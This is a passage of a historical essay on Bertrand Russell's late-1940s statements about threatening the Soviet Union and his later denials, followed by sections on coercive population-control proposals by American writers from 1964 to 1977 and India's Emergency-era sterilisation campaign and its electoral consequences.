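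Russell protested within days, telling Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, that the report was an "intentional misrepresentation". Russell (1948), in *Lord Russell's Address*, told readers of The Times that he had not urged immediate war but did want the democracies to "be prepared to use force if necessary". That was a fair account of his position, but the misquotation persisted. According to Blitz, the biographers Caroline Moorehead and Ray Monk both gave the Reynolds sentence as Russell's own words.

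### Martin, Stone and Lawson

Kingsley Martin, the editor of the New Statesman, retold Russell's views in November 1950 in a column signed "Critic". Lawson, who had heard the talk as a schoolboy, described it in The Spectator (1970) twelve days after Russell died, and again in The Economist in 2001. *Bertrand Russell as a moral force in world politics* (Stone, 1981) is a speech that Stone, an American journalist, gave at a celebration of Russell's centenary in 1972.

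| Version | What the West should do | What the version omits |
|---|---|---|
| Reynolds News, 1948 | Fight before Russia has the bomb, or submit | The condition and the late war |
| Martin, 1950 | Start dropping bombs on Moscow, as "good morals and good politics" | The condition, the threat and the aim of international control |
| Lawson, 1970 | "Go for a merciful quick kill now" | The condition and any offer of terms |
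| Stone, 1972 | "Drop one more bomb on Russia", then make it accept world government | Russia's chance to agree first |
| Lawson, 2001 | Launch a "pre-emptive nuclear strike" | The condition and any offer of terms |

Perkins calls Stone's version a caricature because Russell, in the 1947 speech Stone was discussing, thought it "highly probable" that the Soviets would give way. Stone does reverse Russell's order by putting the bomb before the consent. But he had just read out all ten propositions from that speech, including the one about winning Russia over by diplomacy, and he was summing up a mood that he also found in Churchill and the Labour Party. Stone insisted that the press had not misrepresented Russell in 1948. His best evidence was about a dozen articles going back to August 1945. He also quoted an exchange in which a questioner asked for a more encouraging message for the young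 and Russell replied that he had come to tell the truth as he saw it. That exchange shows Russell's gloom about war, but it does not show him calling for one.

Blitz suggests that these omissions arose because the Westminster audience remembered the alarming answer at the end and forgot the milder recommendation in the talk itself, which seems plausible. Hostility does not explain them. Stone thought Russell one of the greatest men who ever lived, and Lawson had once told interviewers for the secret service that Russell was the living man he most admired. The condition was also short enough for a journalist to include, since Nicolson, reporting the Royal Empire Society speech in December 1947, fitted the terms and the threat into one sentence.

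Two readers wrote to The Spectator accepting Lawson's account (Sibthorp and Beckett 1970, *Philosophic doubt*). Sibthorp, who had organised the meeting, called Lawson's recollection "entirely correct". He had just read it, so his agreement on the details is weak evidence. But he also remembered having great trouble explaining away the talk's implications to the press, so some people evidently heard a call for attack at the time. Griffin, answering Lawson in 2001, said that Russell had favoured containment "backed by a threat of war". This fits the printed text much better than Lawson's account does, though Lawson's account may still be good evidence of how the talk sounded.

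### The Cambridge vote

Martin's column appeared on 18 November 1950. Eight days later the Cambridge University Labour Club censured Russell, then its president, by 28 votes to 8. The archivist's note in BRACERS's *Record Detail for 663* (2014) suggests that the column probably prompted the vote. If so, the students were reacting to one of the least accurate versions of his statements.

BRACERS's *Record Detail for 75436* (2014) quotes Russell's reply of 30 November, in which he said that he had "never advocated a preventive war", as members would know if they "took any trouble to ascertain facts". The denial is true only if "preventive war" excludes a war that follows a rejected ultimatum. The club accepted his resignation the next day, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 75437* (2006). Later that December, in his lecture in Stockholm as winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature, he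 suggested that cities provide bathing pools with mechanical sharks for people who craved excitement, and that anyone who advocated preventive war be made to spend two hours a day with the sharks. Blitz takes the joke as a sign that Russell sincerely believed he had never advocated preventive war himself.

### Russell's denials and admissions

Martin's column also led to Russell's clearest early admission. In April 1951, after a lawyer intervened, the New Statesman printed a long reply in which Russell wrote that he had once thought "the Russians might be induced by threats" to accept the Baruch Plan. Soon afterwards he told a group of London journalists that there had been something to be said for "trying to bully the Russians".

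In October 1953, however, Russell told The Nation, an American weekly, that the story of his supporting a preventive atomic war was "a Communist invention". He blamed one Communist, who had reported the Westminster talk for orthodox newspapers. Perkins identifies the reporter as J. P. Jordi, and BRACERS's *Record Detail for 37015* (2014) adds that Jordi worked for a news agency. One agency dispatch could explain why several papers had similar stories, but not Martin's column two years later. Perkins and Blitz defend the 1953 denial as accurate, because Russell was denying that he had called for an unconditional attack, and he referred readers to his 1951 letter. Readers who did not look up that letter would not have known that he had ever wanted to threaten war.

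A year later Marseille made that position untenable. Russell had written in the Saturday Review in August 1954 that organised war was no longer compatible with human survival. Marseille sent the magazine Russell's letter of May 1948, and the editors printed it that October as "1948 Russell vs. 1954 Russell". Russell replied that he had thought "perhaps the Russians could be compelled" to accept the Baruch Plan. As Perkins points out, this is not literally false, but it hides the harshest part of the letter, where Russell wrote that he did not expect the Russians to yield without war.

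His later explanations do not fit together:

- In 1956 he told an interviewer that the proposal was "the worst thing" he had ever said, as Hayhurst (1991), in *Russell's Anti-Communist Rhetoric Before and After Stalin's Death*, reports.
- In the BBC interview of March 1959, with John Freeman, he followed his unrepentant admission by saying that he had not advocated a nuclear war, and that the odds were that Russia would have given way.
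- Two months later, after a reader set this interview beside the 1953 denial, he wrote that in 1953 he had "completely forgotten" the policy, and that two correspondents had reminded him in 1958. "I have no excuse to offer," he added.
- In his autobiography, in 1969, he mentioned only two statements, both from 1948, and said that he had given the advice casually and soon forgotten it.

Biographers suspect a cover-up mainly because Russell claimed to have forgotten. Ronald Clark could believe that he had forgotten a single speech, but not a long series of articles, and concluded that Russell was trying to brush a warlike period "under the carpet" once he was campaigning for peace. Monk dates the cover-up from the Westminster talk and thinks Russell was protecting his new respectability in the Labour Party. Alan Ryan is less certain, but writes that a deliberate deception would have been "uncharacteristically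 cowardly, and inept too", since anyone could look up the printed record.

Blitz argues that Russell described his position correctly for ten years while critics kept presenting it as a new discovery. In his account, Russell finally became so exasperated that he accepted their term in order to explain what he had meant, and then repeated his own muddled corrections. Blitz does not think there was a cover-up. He compares Russell with Darwin, whose autobiography credits the idea of natural selection to a day spent reading Malthus, although the real history was more complicated.

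Blitz is right that Russell's repeated admissions, in 1951, 1954 and 1958, make a simple cover-up unlikely. But nearly all the mistakes in the autobiography make Russell's record look milder, and if his memory had simply failed, some would probably have made it look worse. Perkins offers a better explanation. He thinks Russell had forgotten the letter to Marseille, one item in an enormous correspondence, and was embarrassed by what he found in it. On this account, Russell then confessed to the lesser offence of having briefly supported a threat that he expected to work, and blamed his earlier denials on his memory. Perkins suspects that Russell feared losing his effectiveness as a leader of the peace movement, which is a guess but fits the evidence.

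### The record and the campaign against the bomb

By the late 1950s Russell was calling for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally, and opponents could easily answer him with his old statements. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, Russell (1959) complained that they were using what he had said ten years earlier "to impair the force" of what he was now saying. The argument also reached people who had never read him. In the early 1960s a schoolboy named Christopher Perry refused to join his school's Cadet Corps, partly because of Russell's example. Perry wrote to Russell that a naval commander had told him not to believe anything Russell said, because Russell had once advocated war with Russia. Russell falsely replied that he had only said "privately" that the West might consider war.

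Russell gave a better answer in public. He wrote that nobody accuses a passenger of inconsistency for leaving a broken-down train and finding another way to the same destination. His aim had always been to prevent a war in which both sides had weapons of mass destruction. A threat might have served that aim while only America had the bomb, but not once Russia had one too.

This mostly answers the charge of inconsistency. Lawson, who thought Russell had wanted an immediate attack, agreed that his later unilateralism was "a logical development" of his reasoning in 1948. But the analogy doesn't show that the first policy was wise, and a critic could reasonably ask whether someone who had been so sure of one drastic remedy was now too sure of another. A letter published in The Spectator under the title *Philosophic doubt* (1970) made this argument. The writer recalled that Russell had urged Britain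 to disarm in the face of Hitler, then supported preventive war, then returned to unilateral disarmament, and advised readers to remember his mathematical work instead of "the old man taking part in a sit-in".

Many opponents did not need Russell's old quotations to criticise him. Hardie (1963) compared him to the preacher Savonarola, with fission in place of hellfire, and accused him of frightening young people out of their wits. When Russell (1961) defended unlawful protest against nuclear weapons in *Civil disobedience*, the New Statesman's editors printed the article with a note rejecting both his assumptions and the tactics he was using at the time.

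### What did the attacks cost?

Russell's losses directly traceable to the attacks were small. He gave up the presidency of a student club, and for twenty years he had to keep answering the same question. He also complained in 1951 that men he might have worked with had come to treat him as an enemy. That could have been a serious loss, but he didn't name any of the men.

Russell's reputation with the British government was improving. By early 1949, a few months after the Westminster headlines, he had become, in his own words, "respectable in the eyes of the Establishment", and he received the Order of Merit that year. He lectured at the Imperial Defence College until 1952 and wrote anti-Communist booklets for a series that the Foreign Office helped to fund. Officials had several reasons to value a famous critic of Stalin, so his statements about threatening war do not explain all of this,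 but they clearly did not put officials off.

Russell's anti-Soviet record gave him some protection when he began campaigning against the hydrogen bomb at the end of 1954. Bone's *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* explains that critics often dismissed peace campaigners in those years as Soviet sympathisers, and that Russell was less exposed to the charge than most. When he agreed to speak for a Communist-linked peace committee in 1955, two of his allies warned him about appearing too close to Communists. His protection came from decades of criticising Soviet rule, so he would probably have had much of it without proposing an ultimatum. It was incomplete, because the American philosopher Sidney Hook still accused him of letting Communists use him.

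The Russell–Einstein Manifesto is the best evidence that Russell's old statements did not isolate him. In this appeal of July 1955, eleven scientists and thinkers warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end human life. Russell began collecting signatures within months of the Saturday Review publishing his letter to Marseille, the most damaging document of all. Einstein signed a few days before he died. He and Russell had disagreed about threatening Russia in 1947, and he may well have known the worst of Russell's statements, because Marseille had sent him a typed copy of the letter in May 1948, according to the archivists' note on Russell's *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Communist physicist, also signed, although he led the World Peace Council, whose supporters had dismissed advocates of world government, including Russell, as American stooges.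 The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament from 1957.

Martin, the editor who had written of bombs on Moscow, also came round. In 1957 he asked Russell to comment on the proofs of an article in which the novelist J. B. Priestley urged Britain to renounce nuclear weapons, and Russell (1957) replied with a sympathetic letter. That December Martin hosted a meeting to discuss a national campaign. He helped to found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which began early the next year with Russell as its president.

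The attacks are therefore unlikely to have done serious harm to Russell's leadership. The evidence is weaker on whether they harmed the campaign itself, because nobody measured how many people stayed away after hearing an argument like the naval commander's. Russell also had advantages that few campaigners share. He was world-famous before he made the statements, and Stalin's death and the hydrogen bomb gave him an honest reason to change his policy before the campaign started.

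Russell's reputation may have suffered more after his death. Lawson noticed in 1970 that most obituaries left the episode out, and that a Guardian editorial called the record "still in doubt". Clark's biography later devoted a chapter to it. A reader cited Clark in The Spectator's *Safety and survival* (1996), "lest Russell should be given undue credit" for his moral stand against nuclear weapons. The reader correctly stated that Russell had wanted to threaten the Russians first and attack only if necessary, and evidently thought this was damaging enough without exaggeration.

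## What coercive measures did population-control advocates propose?

Between 1964 and 1977, American writers on population discussed taxes on children, tradable licences to have them, compulsory sterilisation, sterilants in food or water, and food aid that depended on birth control. Few wanted compulsion straight away. Most presented it as a last resort or as one option in a survey of possible measures, and the main campaigning groups officially asked for voluntary measures. The clearest exception is Ehrlich, who wrote in *The Population Bomb* that the United States should have pressed India to sterilise every father of three or more children.

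### Why Davis thought contraception was not enough

By 1967 more than thirty governments were trying or planning to slow population growth, nearly all of them by distributing contraceptives so that couples could have the number of children they wanted. In *Population Policy*, the Berkeley sociologist Kingsley Davis (1967) objected that couples wanted too many children. He thought family planning was good for women and worth keeping, but it could only prevent unwanted births, and he saw no reason why millions of private decisions should add up to the total a country needed.

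He worked this out for Taiwan, which supporters of family planning treated as their showpiece. Married women there were having about 6.5 children each and wanted, he estimated, about 4.5. If they all used perfect contraception and life expectancy reached 70, the population would still grow by nearly 3 per cent a year and double in about 24 years. Even if Taiwanese couples later came to want 3.4 children, the number white American women then considered ideal, the population would still double in 41 years.

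If people's wishes were the problem, governments would have to change those wishes. Davis suggested making it financially worthwhile to stay single or have a small family. Governments could pay people to be sterilised, cover the cost of abortions, charge a substantial fee for marriage licences and tax children. They could also stop favouring parents in taxes, public housing and student grants. He wanted women to have equal pay and interests that competed with motherhood, but added that they "could be required to work outside the home".

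Davis wrote that direct compulsion was unnecessary and would provoke violent opposition. Yet his examples of possible measures on the next page include compulsory abortion of illegitimate pregnancies, which he neither argued for nor withdrew. He was much clearer about his purpose in listing a "catalogue of horrors" that would probably lower the birth rate: scarce housing, failing city transport, unemployment and haphazard political arrests. He said no government would adopt such hardships to control population, and used the list to argue for finding attractive alternatives to family life.

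Davis's reasoning about unwanted births was sound, but he underestimated how far people's wishes would change. American fertility fell below replacement level in the early 1970s and Taiwan's in the mid-1980s, both without compulsory limits. This fits his view that work, schooling and city life determine how many children people want, but counts against his belief that these changes would stop well short of what was needed. He already had some evidence that fertility could fall below replacement. At Swedish birth and death rates between 1930 and 1942, 100 women would have left only 81 daughters to replace them, which he attributed to the Depression.

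### Hardin's pasture

In December 1968 Garrett Hardin, an ecologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, stated the problem more generally in "The Tragedy of the Commons". He described a pasture open to everyone, where a herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but shares the damage from extra grazing with every other herder.

Hardin used no detailed figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Ten herders share a pasture and keep ten cows each. A cow earns $200 a year minus $1 for every cow on the pasture, so with 100 cows, each cow earns $100 and each herder $1,000. If one herder adds an eleventh cow, every cow earns $99. He then makes 11 × $99 = $1,089, a gain of $89. The other nine herders lose $10 each, or $90 in all, so the group as a whole is $1 worse off.

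If all ten herders add a cow, there are 110 cows earning $90 each, and every herder makes $990, less than the original $1,000. Each herder could still gain by adding another cow, and this remains true until there are about 180 cows, when each earns roughly a third of the original amount.

A fee of $90 on every cow beyond a herder's tenth would prevent this, because the eleventh cow would then lose its owner a dollar. All ten herders have good reason to vote for the fee, although it binds each of them. Hardin called such an arrangement "mutual coercion", and some of his examples, such as taxes and parking meters, were mild. He thought people had to give up the freedom to have as many children as they liked, but he did not say what rule should replace it.

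The argument applies to births only if parents keep most of the benefit of an extra child and pass most of the cost to other people. Hardin thought the welfare state had this effect, because it supports children whose parents cannot. But parents pay for a great deal themselves, and their children grow up to work and pay taxes, so other people may even gain from an extra birth. The premise is also weakest for poor countries, where populations were growing fastest, because they had hardly any welfare state.

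Couples would also have to keep wanting more children for as long as others shared the cost. A herder can always use another $89, but most parents reach a point where they don't want another baby even if somebody else pays. The large falls in fertility since 1968 show that this point can change a lot.

Hardin argued on evolutionary grounds that appeals to conscience would fail. People who respond to them have fewer children than people who ignore them, so each generation will contain fewer conscientious people. The argument holds only if children inherit their parents' attitude to family size strongly enough to outweigh schooling and fashion. The process would also be slow. Ehrlich dismissed worries about the inheritance of intelligence partly because he thought genetic effects over four or five generations were irrelevant to a crisis in the present one.

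The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented pastures, forests and fisheries that local users had managed for generations under their own rules. Her cases show that a commons can survive without private ownership or control by a distant state. They are weaker evidence against coercion, Hardin's remedy, because many of those users fined people who broke the rules. The users also knew one another and could count each other's cows, which made their rules far easier to enforce than a limit on births across a whole country.

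The fee on cows is easy to defend because the people who pay it all agreed to it. A limit on births is harder to defend, because a majority who want two children lose very little by forbidding a third, while the burden falls on the minority who want more. When one country imposes the limit on another, the coercion is not mutual at all, which is a serious problem for Ehrlich's foreign policy.

### What Ehrlich recommended in *The Population Bomb*

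Ehrlich took much of his case against family planning from Davis, whom he quoted. He wanted the United States to act first so that it could tell other countries to "do as we do". He also thought Americans used far too much, and estimated that they consumed well over half of the world's raw materials. *U.S. Population Growth and Family Planning*, a review of the debate, gives lower figures for particular resources. In 1966 the United States had about 6 per cent of the world's people and consumed 34 per cent of its energy and 29 per cent of its steel.

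**Compulsion in the United States.** Ehrlich supported compulsion if voluntary methods failed, but he never specified what form it would take, how long to try voluntary methods or what would count as their failure. He wanted a federal Department of Population and Environment with power "to take whatever steps are necessary" to reach a reasonable population size.

Ehrlich recommended taxes and bonuses outright, as perhaps the most workable system. Each of a couple's first two children would add $600 to their taxable income, and each later child $1,200. In his example, parents earning $25,000 with ten children would pay tax on $35,800. A family with three children and an income of $4,000 would pay little or nothing, because he wanted to guarantee everyone enough for food, clothing and shelter. He also proposed grants for couples who married at 25 or later, prizes for every five years of childless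 marriage, lotteries open only to the childless, and prizes for men who had a vasectomy before having more than two children. Whether any of this was coercive depends on the amounts, and Ehrlich expected to experiment until the financial pressure was strong enough to reach the population target.

Ehrlich discussed a plan to add sterilants to water or food and have the government ration the antidote, though he described it only as "often mentioned". He set it aside for practical reasons. A drug that worked on both sexes would be hard to make, male hormones would disrupt the whole population, and the substance might reach livestock. He also thought society would probably fall apart before it accepted the plan, given how people had fought over fluoride. He blamed the lack of a drug on "criminal inadequacy" in medical research and wanted the government to fund more, so he wished the option existed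 even though he did not propose using it. Although C-Fam is hostile to population control, its *The Pursuit of the Unwanted, part 5* fairly describes Ehrlich as considering "the potential for developing" such chemicals.

Officials in India had recently discussed compulsory sterilisation for men with three or more children, and Ehrlich first raised the idea as an example of a plan that would not work. He cited a calculation that 1,000 surgeons would need eight years to operate on the men already eligible, and added that it would be almost impossible to convey to Indian villagers that sterilisation was not castration. Some eighty pages later he recommended the plan anyway. Ehrlich wrote that when the Indian official Sripati Chandrasekhar suggested it, the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors. "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion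 in a good cause," he wrote. This aid would have addressed the shortage of surgeons, but he did not say how to overcome the villagers' fear and misunderstanding.

Ehrlich was endorsing a proposal that an Indian minister had already made. Davis reported in 1967 that India's new health minister hoped to make sterilisation compulsory after a certain number of children. Any account that traces Indian policy to American writers has to allow for this.

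**Withholding food.** In their book *Famine—1975!*, William and Paul Paddock proposed distributing food aid by triage, the practice in military medicine of treating only the casualties whose lives depend on it. They would give no food to countries that could manage without it, such as Libya, or to countries beyond saving, which they thought probably included India. Ehrlich saw "no rational choice" except some form of this strategy, though he left open whether India was beyond saving. He also supported making food aid conditional on population control, and suggested telling villagers by satellite television that their supplies depended on their cooperation.

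Triage is defensible if there is too little food for everyone and someone can reliably identify the hopeless cases. Ehrlich believed there was too little food, and the Paddocks were much too confident that the hopeless cases could be identified. India was roughly self-sufficient in grain within about a decade. Ehrlich also suggested that aid might go to West Pakistan but not to East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Bangladesh's fertility has since fallen from nearly seven children per woman to about two, mostly through voluntary programmes. Making food conditional on birth control raises a different objection, that it is coercive under almost any definition because hungry people cannot realistically refuse.

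Ehrlich defended these measures on moral grounds. He thought starvation, plague and nuclear war were coercive too, and that his critics ignored them. When someone claimed an inalienable right to unlimited children, he advised readers to reply with fifteen other rights, including the rights to eat, to drink pure water and to have grandchildren. In his view, people would have to give up the first right to keep the other fifteen. That would be worthwhile if large families really endangered the other rights and milder measures could not protect them, but both claims depended on his forecast of famine.

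Ehrlich asked his readers to do much less. He suggested sixteen points for letters to politicians, such as the need for better contraceptives and a stable population, and none mentions compulsion. He also reprinted six letters that people had sent. The writers' requests included a change in Catholic teaching on birth control, television programmes about population, and foreign aid tied to "strong population control programs". None asked for compulsory sterilisation. A reader could follow all of his practical advice without campaigning for the measures that later made the book notorious.

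### Licences, a survey and a textbook

In *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964), the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed giving every girl certificates for about 2.2 children, divided into tenths that she could sell, give away or add to. She would need ten tenths to have a child. A woman who wanted one child could sell twelve of her twenty-two, and a woman who wanted three would have to buy eight. Boulding knew that people found the idea funny, but he meant it seriously. He thought it combined the least social control that would work with the most personal freedom.

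Ehrlich's child tax and Boulding's licences would both put a price on having children. Under the tax, the government would set the price but not the number of births. Boulding's scheme would instead fix the number of births and let the market set the price of a licence, which makes the total more certain but the cost to a poor family less predictable. Boulding expected the scheme to reduce inequality, because rich people would buy licences from poor people. However, a poor woman who wanted three children might not be able to afford the extra licence. The scheme also needs a penalty for having a child without a licence, and any penalty strong enough to enforce the limit would make it coercive.

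Bernard Berelson, president of the Population Council, a research organisation in New York, collected 29 proposals of this kind in "Beyond Family Planning" (1969). They ranged from better maternity care to Boulding's licences and compulsory sterilisation. He judged each group of proposals by six criteria:

- whether the technology was ready;
- whether governments would accept it;
- whether officials could run it;
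- whether the country could afford it;
- whether it was ethically acceptable;
- whether it would work.

Berelson rated involuntary control high for affordability and effectiveness and low on the other four criteria. The effectiveness rating means little by itself, because a programme cannot lower births if the technology does not exist or officials cannot run it. He found no easy alternative to voluntary family planning, and recommended improving it and researching the other proposals further.

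A month after Berelson's article appeared in Science, Frederick Jaffe, a senior officer of Planned Parenthood, sent him a similar list. Jaffe's *Memorandum to Bernard Berelson* (1969) tabulated proposals for reducing American fertility, including fertility control agents, compulsory education of children and encouraging homosexuality. In a note under the table, Jaffe credited the proposals mainly to Davis and several others, among them the physicist William Shockley. Without that note, the table could easily be mistaken for Planned Parenthood's own plan. Later that year, Jaffe co-wrote an article in Science defending voluntary programmes.

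*Ecoscience* (1977), a textbook by Paul and Anne Ehrlich and John Holdren, is harder to classify. Its few pages on involuntary measures discussed sterilising women after their second or third child, and a contraceptive capsule that doctors would implant at puberty and remove only with official permission. The authors set strict safety requirements for putting sterilants in water, and wrote that the risk of unforeseen side effects counted against using any such drug. Elsewhere they reported a legal opinion that the American constitution might permit compulsory population laws, even ones requiring abortion, in a severe enough crisis.

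The three authors preferred milder methods, but they did not always write neutrally. When discussing India's recent move towards compulsory sterilisation, they stressed how little choice its government felt it had, and they doubted that education would work in time. Their position was milder than the advice about India in *The Population Bomb*, but it fell short of opposing coercion.

### Who in the movement wanted compulsion?

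The strongest supporters of coercive measures were mostly individual scientists. Melvin Ketchel, a physiologist, argued in 1968 for developing an agent that governments could use to lower the fertility of whole populations. Shockley wanted all girls to be temporarily sterilised, reversible with government permission. Ehrlich wrote that "many of my colleagues" thought some compulsory regulation of births would be necessary, but he gave no names or numbers, so his statement is weak evidence of how common the view was.

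Agreement with Davis was more widespread and did not imply support for compulsion. In *Obstacles to Population Control* (Jaffe, Sweezy and Davis, 1968), an exchange of letters in Science, one correspondent called Davis's article excellent and thought it understated the neglect of alternatives to family planning. The National Academy of Sciences' population committee was less enthusiastic, accepting that zero growth "may be essential in the long run" but seeing little support for it among governments. Ehrlich called this pompous, then reported that the committee's chairman had told him he agreed with Davis almost completely.

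Organisations were generally more cautious than their best-known members. Zero Population Growth, which Ehrlich led, campaigned for two-child families, easier access to contraception and legal abortion. The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, published *The Population Bomb* jointly with Ballantine. The club's executive director, David Brower, wrote in the foreword that groups like his had been "much too calm" about population. He hoped people would limit their numbers but did not mention compulsion. By 1970 the club's board had called for a stable American population by 1990 and for wide access to birth control, but not for compulsory limits.

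The Population Council and Planned Parenthood mostly defended voluntary programmes. Some of their reasons were practical, such as the risk that threatening people with sterilisation could scare them away from clinics. Others thought coercion was wrong. *Ethics and Population Control*, a law-review article, raises another objection to measures beyond voluntary family planning: there may be ways to relieve the underlying problem, such as overcrowding, without limiting births. In 1972 a federal commission under John D. Rockefeller III, the Population Council's founder, recommended that the United States welcome a stable population and reach it by voluntary means.

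Campaigners who wanted fewer births and those who wanted women to choose could work together for years because contraception and legal abortion served both aims. They disagreed about what to do if women with free access to contraception still chose to have three or four children. *Foundations of Fertility Policy*, a study of federal programmes, traces the government's "hazy" policy to its failure to settle this disagreement. Outsiders also found it hard to tell the two groups apart, since both used the phrase "population control".

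## How did opponents use coercion against the population movement?

Critics began accusing the population movement of coercion in the late 1960s, when they could point to proposals like Ehrlich's and to abuses at some American clinics. The charge did far more damage after the Indian government sterilised over eight million people in a year and China started punishing couples for having a second child. From the mid-1980s, American conservatives used it to cut funding for the United Nations' population agency, whose own programmes were officially voluntary.

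### The early critics

Barry Commoner, a biologist in St Louis and one of the best-known American environmentalists, thought population was the wrong target. In *The Closing Circle* (1971) he blamed most American pollution on products that industry had adopted since the Second World War, such as detergents, plastics and synthetic pesticides. The US population had grown by roughly 40 per cent since 1946, while many pollutants had increased several times over. Ehrlich and Holdren answered that the causes multiply each other, and wrote environmental impact as I = P × A × T, where P is population, A is affluence (consumption per person) and T is the damage per unit of consumption.

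Suppose a pollutant increases fivefold while the population grows by 40 per cent. Pollution per person has risen by a factor of 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6, so without population growth the pollutant would still have increased about 3.6 times. With numbers like these, Commoner was right that technology and consumption mattered more, although population growth made things worse. He regarded compulsory limits on births as political repression, and compared them to saving a leaking ship by throwing passengers overboard. The comparison is strongest if he was right about the causes, because compulsion is much harder to excuse when births are a minor part of the problem.

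Some Black activists made a graver charge. Delegates to the 1967 Black Power Conference in Newark passed a resolution that equated birth control with genocide, and the comedian Dick Gregory made a similar case in Ebony magazine in 1971. Their best evidence came from clinics rather than books. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, had two Black sisters sterilised, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had signed the consent form with a cross. The following year a federal judge, Gerhard Gesell, found that federal programmes were paying to sterilise 100,000 to 150,000 poor people a year, and that officials had pressured an unknown number of them by threatening to withdraw their welfare benefits.

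Many Black women still wanted contraception. Shirley Chisholm, the first Black woman in Congress, dismissed the charge that family planning was genocide as "male rhetoric, for male ears". When activists in Pittsburgh got family-planning services suspended in poor neighbourhoods in 1968, local Black women campaigned to restore them.

The Catholic Church opposed even contraception that couples chose freely, so it would have opposed the population movement if nobody had ever proposed compulsion. When Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the ban on contraception in July 1968, two months after *The Population Bomb* came out, he also warned that governments might one day impose contraception on everyone. Events in India later gave that warning some support.

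In August 1974, in Bucharest, the United Nations held its first conference of governments on population policy. The United States and its allies wanted a plan with targets for lower birth rates. Algeria, Argentina and others objected that rich countries were talking about births to avoid talking about trade and aid, and China's delegates dismissed the population explosion as a false alarm. The final plan left targets to each country and affirmed that couples have the right to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have.

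This was a defeat for the movement, but it had more to do with sovereignty than with the treatment of individuals. India and China both resisted population targets from abroad, then imposed harsher ones themselves. India's health minister, Karan Singh, told the conference that development was the best contraceptive, but less than two years later he announced the policy under which Indian states sterilised millions of people. China's one-child policy followed in 1980.

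### India's sterilisation campaign

On 12 June 1975 a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral misconduct (Scott, *Gender and Power*). Two weeks later she declared a state of emergency. She jailed opponents without trial, censored the press and postponed elections. Her younger son Sanjay, who held no government post, took over the family planning drive.

India's government announced in April 1976 that states could pass laws for compulsory sterilisation. Maharashtra's legislature passed a bill covering couples with three or more children, but the central government did not approve it. In practice, officials did the compelling. Policemen, train conductors and senior civil servants all had sterilisation quotas, according to a history quoted in Bet On It's *India, 1977*, and public servants who missed their targets could lose their pay or their jobs. Sur (2022), in *The Legacy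 of Authoritarianism in a Democracy*, adds that some citizens had to show a sterilisation certificate to get housing, irrigation, subsidised food or public health care, penalties that a poor family could find as hard to resist as a law.

Published sterilisation totals differ mainly because they cover different periods. NPTEL's *Module 10*, part of an Indian university course, gives 2.67 million sterilisations for the year to March 1976 and 8.26 million for the year to March 1977. Most writers quote only the second figure, rounded. The Shah Commission, an inquiry set up by the next government, reported 10.7 million for both years against a target of 6.74 million, according to Deccan Herald's *Over 1.07 cr sterilised during Emergency, exceeding target of 67.4 lakh* (2025). NPTEL's figures add up to a similar total, 10.9 million. Both two-year totals include nearly three months before the Emergency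 began. A 1983 World Bank report gave only 1.4 million for 1975–76, which looks like the previous year's figure.

The commission also received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation and 548 complaints about the sterilisation of unmarried people, according to a written answer in the Lok Sabha (2025), the lower house of India's parliament. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) gives 1,690 deaths, perhaps because it leaves out some smaller states. The higher figure is about one death per 6,000 operations and covers only reported deaths.

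Some people chose the operation. Sur cites a survey of people sterilised during the campaign, in which 72 per cent said government officials had influenced them, 19 per cent said they had acted on their own initiative, and 9 per cent said friends or relatives had persuaded them. Nobody mentioned money, which is a little surprising because the number of sterilisations before the Emergency had risen and fallen with the payments on offer. "Influence" could mean anything from a nurse's advice to a threat. But the commission heard of 110,701 sterilisations of people whom the programme's own rules excluded, such as those over 55 or with fewer than two children. So many seem unlikely without heavy pressure on officials to fill quotas.

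The campaign did not even lower births noticeably. Pelras and Renk compared birth rates across the Indian states for 1971–76 and 1976–81. Rates fell in every state, but no faster in the states that had sterilised the most people.

### The 1977 election

In January 1977 Indira Gandhi unexpectedly called an election, released opposition leaders and lifted press censorship. With two months until the vote, her opponents formed a coalition and agreed to field their strongest candidate in each district, according to the history that Econlib (2008) quotes. They campaigned on the abuses of the Emergency, and newspapers could now report on the sterilisation camps. Pelras and Renk cite a count of 400 newspaper articles from the six weeks before the vote, of which 274 treated the family-planning programme as a problem.

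Gandhi's Congress party, which had governed India since independence, fell from 352 seats to 154, and she lost her own seat. EBSCO's reference entry on the campaign calls forced sterilisation the decisive issue. The results fit that fairly well, since Congress lost the largest share of seats in the states with the most coercion. But the united opposition also mattered. Congress's vote share fell by about nine percentage points, and under first-past-the-post a party can lose far more seats when its opponents stop splitting the vote.

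Sur tried to measure the effect using the results of every national election from 1962 to 2019, which covered about 89,600 candidacies. Sur used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Congress candidates' results after the Emergency with the change in everyone else's. Congress candidates' vote share was about 4.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and their chance of winning was 28 points lower. These estimates include the effects of everything that set Congress apart after 1977, such as the arrests, the censorship and any decline that was coming anyway.

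To isolate the effect of sterilisation, Sur then compared states by how much sterilisations had risen from the previous year. In a state with the average increase, to more than four times the previous year's number, Congress's vote share in later elections fell by about 3 percentage points and its chance of winning by about 12. The estimated loss of vote share was about 7 points in 1977, close to zero in 2014 and about 5 points in 2019.

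Pelras and Renk ran a similar test and found the 1977 effect but no lasting one, except perhaps in 1989, when a corruption scandal was hurting Congress. They measured coercion by how far each state overshot its official target, and used state totals instead of individual candidates. Their conclusion is more believable than Sur's. Sur calculated the margins of error as if each constituency supplied separate evidence, but the sterilisation figure is the same for every constituency in a state, so the later effects look more certain than they are. The most coercive states were also mostly in the north, around Delhi, where new parties rose against Congress in later decades for other reasons. Coercion probably helped to remove Indira Gandhi's government in 1977, but voters returned her to power in January 1980 with 353 seats.

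### Distrust of health services

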